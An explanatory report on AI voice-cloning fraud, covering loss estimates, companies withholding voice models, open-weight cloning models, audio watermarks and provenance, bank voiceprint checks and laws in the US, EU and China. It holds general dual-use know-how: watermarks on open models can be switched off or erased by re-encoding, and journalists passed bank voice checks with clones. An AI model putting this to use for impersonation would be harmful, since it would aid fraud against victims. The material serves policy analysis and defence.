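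The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The group seems to have scaled up the FBI's number to allow for unreported crime. If so, its estimate has the same uncertainty about what counts as AI-enabled fraud.

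Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly 20% more than the year before, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). The FTC did not say how much of this involved AI. Reports of government impersonation rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which scammers can send in bulk without voice cloning.

Europol warned in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) that generative AI helps fraudsters personalise their approaches and make them more convincing. The warning is a judgement about how fraud is changing and does not include an estimate of the losses.

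Surveys and company statistics need more caution. McAfee, which sells security software, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries in 2023. Of those, 10% said they had encountered an AI voice scam, and another 15% said they knew someone who had. But people who get a suspicious call usually have no way to check whether the voice was cloned.

Pindrop reported in 2025 that deepfake fraud attempts had risen by more than 1,300% during 2024, from an average of one a month to seven a day. These two figures cannot both describe the same count, because a 1,300% rise is a 14-fold increase and going from one a month to seven a day is about a 200-fold increase. Pindrop will also find more deepfakes as its detection software improves and more customers use it, even if scammers don't make more.

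## Whether safeguards and laws reach open-weight tools

Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, so those who worry about impersonation have to act beforehand. The simplest option is not to publish, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each withheld the weights of a voice model in 2023 or 2024.

### The voice models that companies held back

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. The model could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, according to Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023). Meta kept the model and code private, citing "the potential risks of misuse", but published audio samples and a research paper. The paper described a classifier for telling Voicebox's output from real speech. The classifier was built for Voicebox, so it could not be relied on to detect other models' output.

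A year later, *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported that a Microsoft model had reached human parity, meaning its speech scored at least as well as real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. The result covered only two sets of test recordings. On its *VALL-E Family* page, Microsoft ruled out a product or wider access for now, and listed impersonation and fooling voice identification as risks. Microsoft thought any use on real speakers should include a way to confirm their approval and a detector for synthetic speech.

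In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which could imitate a voice from a 15-second sample. In March 2024, OpenAI said in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it would preview the model but not release it widely, because imitating people's voices carried serious risks, especially in an election year. A small group of partners could use it if they obtained each speaker's explicit consent and told listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

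Open models caught up fairly quickly. *MaskGCT* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) described a voice-cloning model whose weights were public by October 2024, about 16 months after Meta announced its Voicebox model. Listeners rated resemblance to the speaker from 1 to 5, giving MaskGCT 4.27, Voicebox 3.80 and genuine recordings of the speakers 4.05. MaskGCT also sounded more natural than Voicebox, though it got slightly more words wrong (2.6% against 2.0%).

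Two earlier open models, VoiceCraft and XTTS-v2, scored only 3.52 and 3.02 in the same test, so Meta's decision probably kept a better cloning tool from the public for more than a year.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) released *F5-TTS*, an open model, in October, only four months after VALL-E 2. Its word error rate was 2.42%, compared with 2.44% for VALL-E 2. The two models were tested on different selections of the same audiobook recordings, so the figures show that they were close but not which was better. OpenAI published no comparable scores for Voice Engine, so it is unclear when open models matched it.

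F5-TTS also shows why withholding a model gives only temporary protection. Chen and colleagues, most of them at universities, trained it in a little over a week on eight data-centre graphics chips, using a public collection of speech. It could produce ten seconds of speech in about a second and a half on a single high-end gaming card.

Both open models did well mainly on calm, read speech, but a scam call may need to imitate a relative crying. When Wang and colleagues tested emotional speech, listeners rated MaskGCT 0.31 points less natural than real recordings and Voicebox 0.65 points less natural, on a scale from −3 to 3.

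The delays probably did little to hinder scammers, who could already use commercial cloning products with weak consent checks. OpenAI has since allowed some customers to clone voices from recordings, though its current developer guide limits this to those it deems eligible. Along with the recording to be cloned, they must submit one of the speaker reading a set consent statement, and the service rejects the request if the two voices do not match. An open-weight developer could write the same check, but a user running the model on their own computer could remove it.

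### Releasing a model without its cloning component

Some developers publish a speech model but withhold the part that copies a new voice. The French research laboratory Kyutai did this "to prevent abuse" when it released an open text-to-speech model in July 2025 (Kyutai, 2025). Users could choose from hundreds of prepared voices but could not add one from their own recording.

Mistral, a French AI company, took a similar approach in March 2026. The public weights of its text-to-speech model lack the component that turns a recording into a voice the model can use, according to the documentation in vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Anyone who wants a custom voice has to use Mistral's own platform, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that native speakers preferred the model's cloned voices to those of ElevenLabs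 Flash v2.5, a leading commercial product, in 68.4% of blind comparisons, but that result applies to the service Mistral controls, not to the weights scammers can download.

Leaving out a component is harder to get around than adding a safeguard, because the user has nothing to switch off. A skilled team might build a replacement, but most scammers could not. However, they can use another model that clones voices, such as MaskGCT, F5-TTS or Kyutai's own later and smaller model. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, the documentation for that smaller model, explains how to prepare a voice from an audio file.

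### Eleven days of VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open speech model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September because, according to the log in its *VibeVoice* (2025), it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The log has no details of what they did, so the episode is evidence of misuse but not specifically of fraud.

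The withdrawal was partial. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and other people have uploaded copies of a larger version Microsoft took down. One copy came with the original model card, which lists Microsoft's safeguards, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests for spotting patterns of abuse. Microsoft also promises in the card to update the repository if it learns of undesired behaviour, but it cannot update other people's repositories or make people who run the model privately keep a log.

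Removing the code may still have deterred casual users, who would have had to find a copy and get it working. It would not have stopped suppliers like the makers of the Haotian face-swap program, who package such tools for people who cannot set them up.

### How a watermark gets into a voice

An audio watermark is a set of changes to the sound wave that are too faint for a listener to notice. Developers usually train two neural networks together. One adds a pattern representing a short string of bits to finished speech, and the other learns to read those bits back. During training, the developers penalise changes that people could hear and distort the audio, so that the first network learns to add patterns that survive compression and editing.

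To check a clip, someone runs the second network on it and compares the resulting bits with the expected string. If the string has 16 bits and unmarked speech produces bits at random, about one in 65,536 unmarked clips will match by chance. Longer strings make false matches rarer but are harder to hide.

Resemble AI, a voice-cloning company, builds a watermark called PerTh into its open Chatterbox models. The company's *PerTh Watermarker* page says the signal runs through the whole clip, so any stretch containing speech is enough to check for it. The signal sits in the same frequencies as the voice, which should make it hard to filter out without damaging the speech. *Chatterbox Turbo* claims nearly 100% detection after MP3 compression and common edits. *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (June 2026) says the watermark is on by default even when people run the model on their own machines.

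However, the default depends on the user's cooperation, because the user controls the software that adds the watermark. Resemble AI can only say that removing it is "explicitly against the intended use". A podcaster or a careless scammer will probably leave it on, but someone planning a large fraud has good reason to remove it.

Kyutai left watermarks out of its model. In its model card, *tts 1.6b en fr*, Kyutai says that users of open models can easily deactivate watermarks, and that in early experiments, one kind of AI-based re-encoding erased those used by existing speech systems. Resemble AI's figure for PerTh covers MP3 compression and common edits, so it does not directly conflict with Kyutai's claim.

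A broader test supports Kyutai's doubts. Yizhu Wen and colleagues (2025) reproduced nine audio watermarking schemes and subjected them to 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, and none withstood every distortion. This weakness affects closed services too, since a scammer can process a clip after downloading it from a company's website. With an open model, however, the scammer can avoid adding a watermark in the first place.

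Under the C2PA provenance standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and others developed, software attaches a signed record to a file of what made it and how it was edited. The signature reveals any later change to the record. But anyone can delete the record, and many websites strip it when users upload a file. The standard is therefore more useful for proving that a recording is genuine than for detecting fakes, for example when a company publishes a statement by its chief executive.

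Provenance records and watermarks do little to protect someone who answers a scam call. Phone calls don't carry provenance records, and victims don't have a tool that can detect every developer's watermark. A missing watermark doesn't show whether a voice is real or AI-generated, because real voices lack one too. Watermarks are more likely to help investigators after a scam, or platforms that scan uploaded audio in bulk.

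### Checks that ignore how the voice was made

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. They store a voiceprint, a numerical summary of how the customer sounds, and compare each caller's voice with it. A good voice clone can pass this check. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox, writing for Vice, got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with a voice he had cloned using ElevenLabs. In November 2024 the BBC reporter Shari Vahl passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax with a clone of her own voice.

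The account holders in these demonstrations already knew their own details, so the results do not show how often criminals succeed. At least in Cox's case, though, the weakness existed without open models. In 2024, OpenAI recommended that banks phase out voice authentication for account access. A bank that does so, or treats a matching voice as only one of several checks, protects its customers against every cloning tool, including models not yet released.

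Calling back on a known number can also help, regardless of which model the scammer used. Even with a perfect copy of a manager's voice, a scammer would need to control the manager's phone. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers through a separate channel might have stopped the Arup fraud, whatever software produced the fake colleagues.

Payment systems can also add checks. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments.

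These checks work less well in romance-baiting, because a victim who trusts the scammer will tell the bank that the payment is genuine. If the victim pays in cryptocurrency, the British rule does not cover the transfer to the scammer.

### Whom the laws bind

A law can apply to the person who makes a scam call, the company that carries it, the service that generates the voice or the developer who published the model. Laws aimed at callers apply equally whether the caller used an open or closed tool, but the authorities have to find the caller. Developers are easier to find, but a developer can comply fully with the law and still lose control of the model.

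The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled on 8 February 2024 that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. The law already required callers to get the recipient's consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice", with exceptions such as emergencies. The ruling took effect immediately, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for at least $500 per call. The FCC can also act against phone companies, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Phone companies are much easier to find than scammers, and they can block calls without knowing which model produced the voice. The ruling now carries less weight in private lawsuits because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law.

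The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule has applied since April 2024. It prohibits posing as a government agency or a business, and lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. It does not cover posing as a victim's grandson, although that is fraud under other laws.

When the FTC adopted the rule, it also proposed covering the impersonation of individuals and making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use their goods or services for impersonation. The supplier proposal was not part of the rule that took effect in 2024, but it could matter a great deal for open models, depending on how courts read "reason to know". Haotian's makers, who advertised to scammers, would have little defence. A laboratory that published a general speech model could usually say truthfully that it knew nothing about any particular user.

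China regulates the services that generate and distribute synthetic media. Its deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' identities and label material that could mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to get the consent of the person depicted. Further rules, in force since September 2025, require visible or audible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and require platforms to check for them. They also forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so.

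These duties apply to a Chinese app built on an open model, but they do little about a copy running privately in a compound in Myanmar, where there is no provider to verify the user.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating open generators directly. It exempts much free and open-source software, but not from the transparency duties in Article 50. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must, as far as technically feasible, mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who uses a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is one. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a few extra months for providers of generators already on the market. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

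Resemble AI cited Article 50 when it explained Chatterbox's default watermark, so the law seems to have influenced at least one open developer before it applied. The law may also lead ordinary users and companies to mark more of their audio. Scammers who leave out the mark break the developer's terms and perhaps the law, but these rules may not deter people who are already committing fraud.

In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would give people a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Its sponsors reintroduced it in Congress in April 2025, after an earlier version failed to pass. The bill would make people liable for publishing unauthorised replicas, and would also cover products and services designed primarily to make them. Performers' unions and record companies support the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that rights holders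 could use the provision on products and services to target software with lawful uses.

The word "primarily" would probably protect most open voice models, because people also use them for audiobooks, translation and restoring speech to patients who have lost it. It would give less protection to someone who adapts such a model to imitate one celebrity and shares the result. Dropping the word would put more pressure on developers, but it would also expose people who publish speech models for ordinary purposes. The weights already in circulation would still be available.
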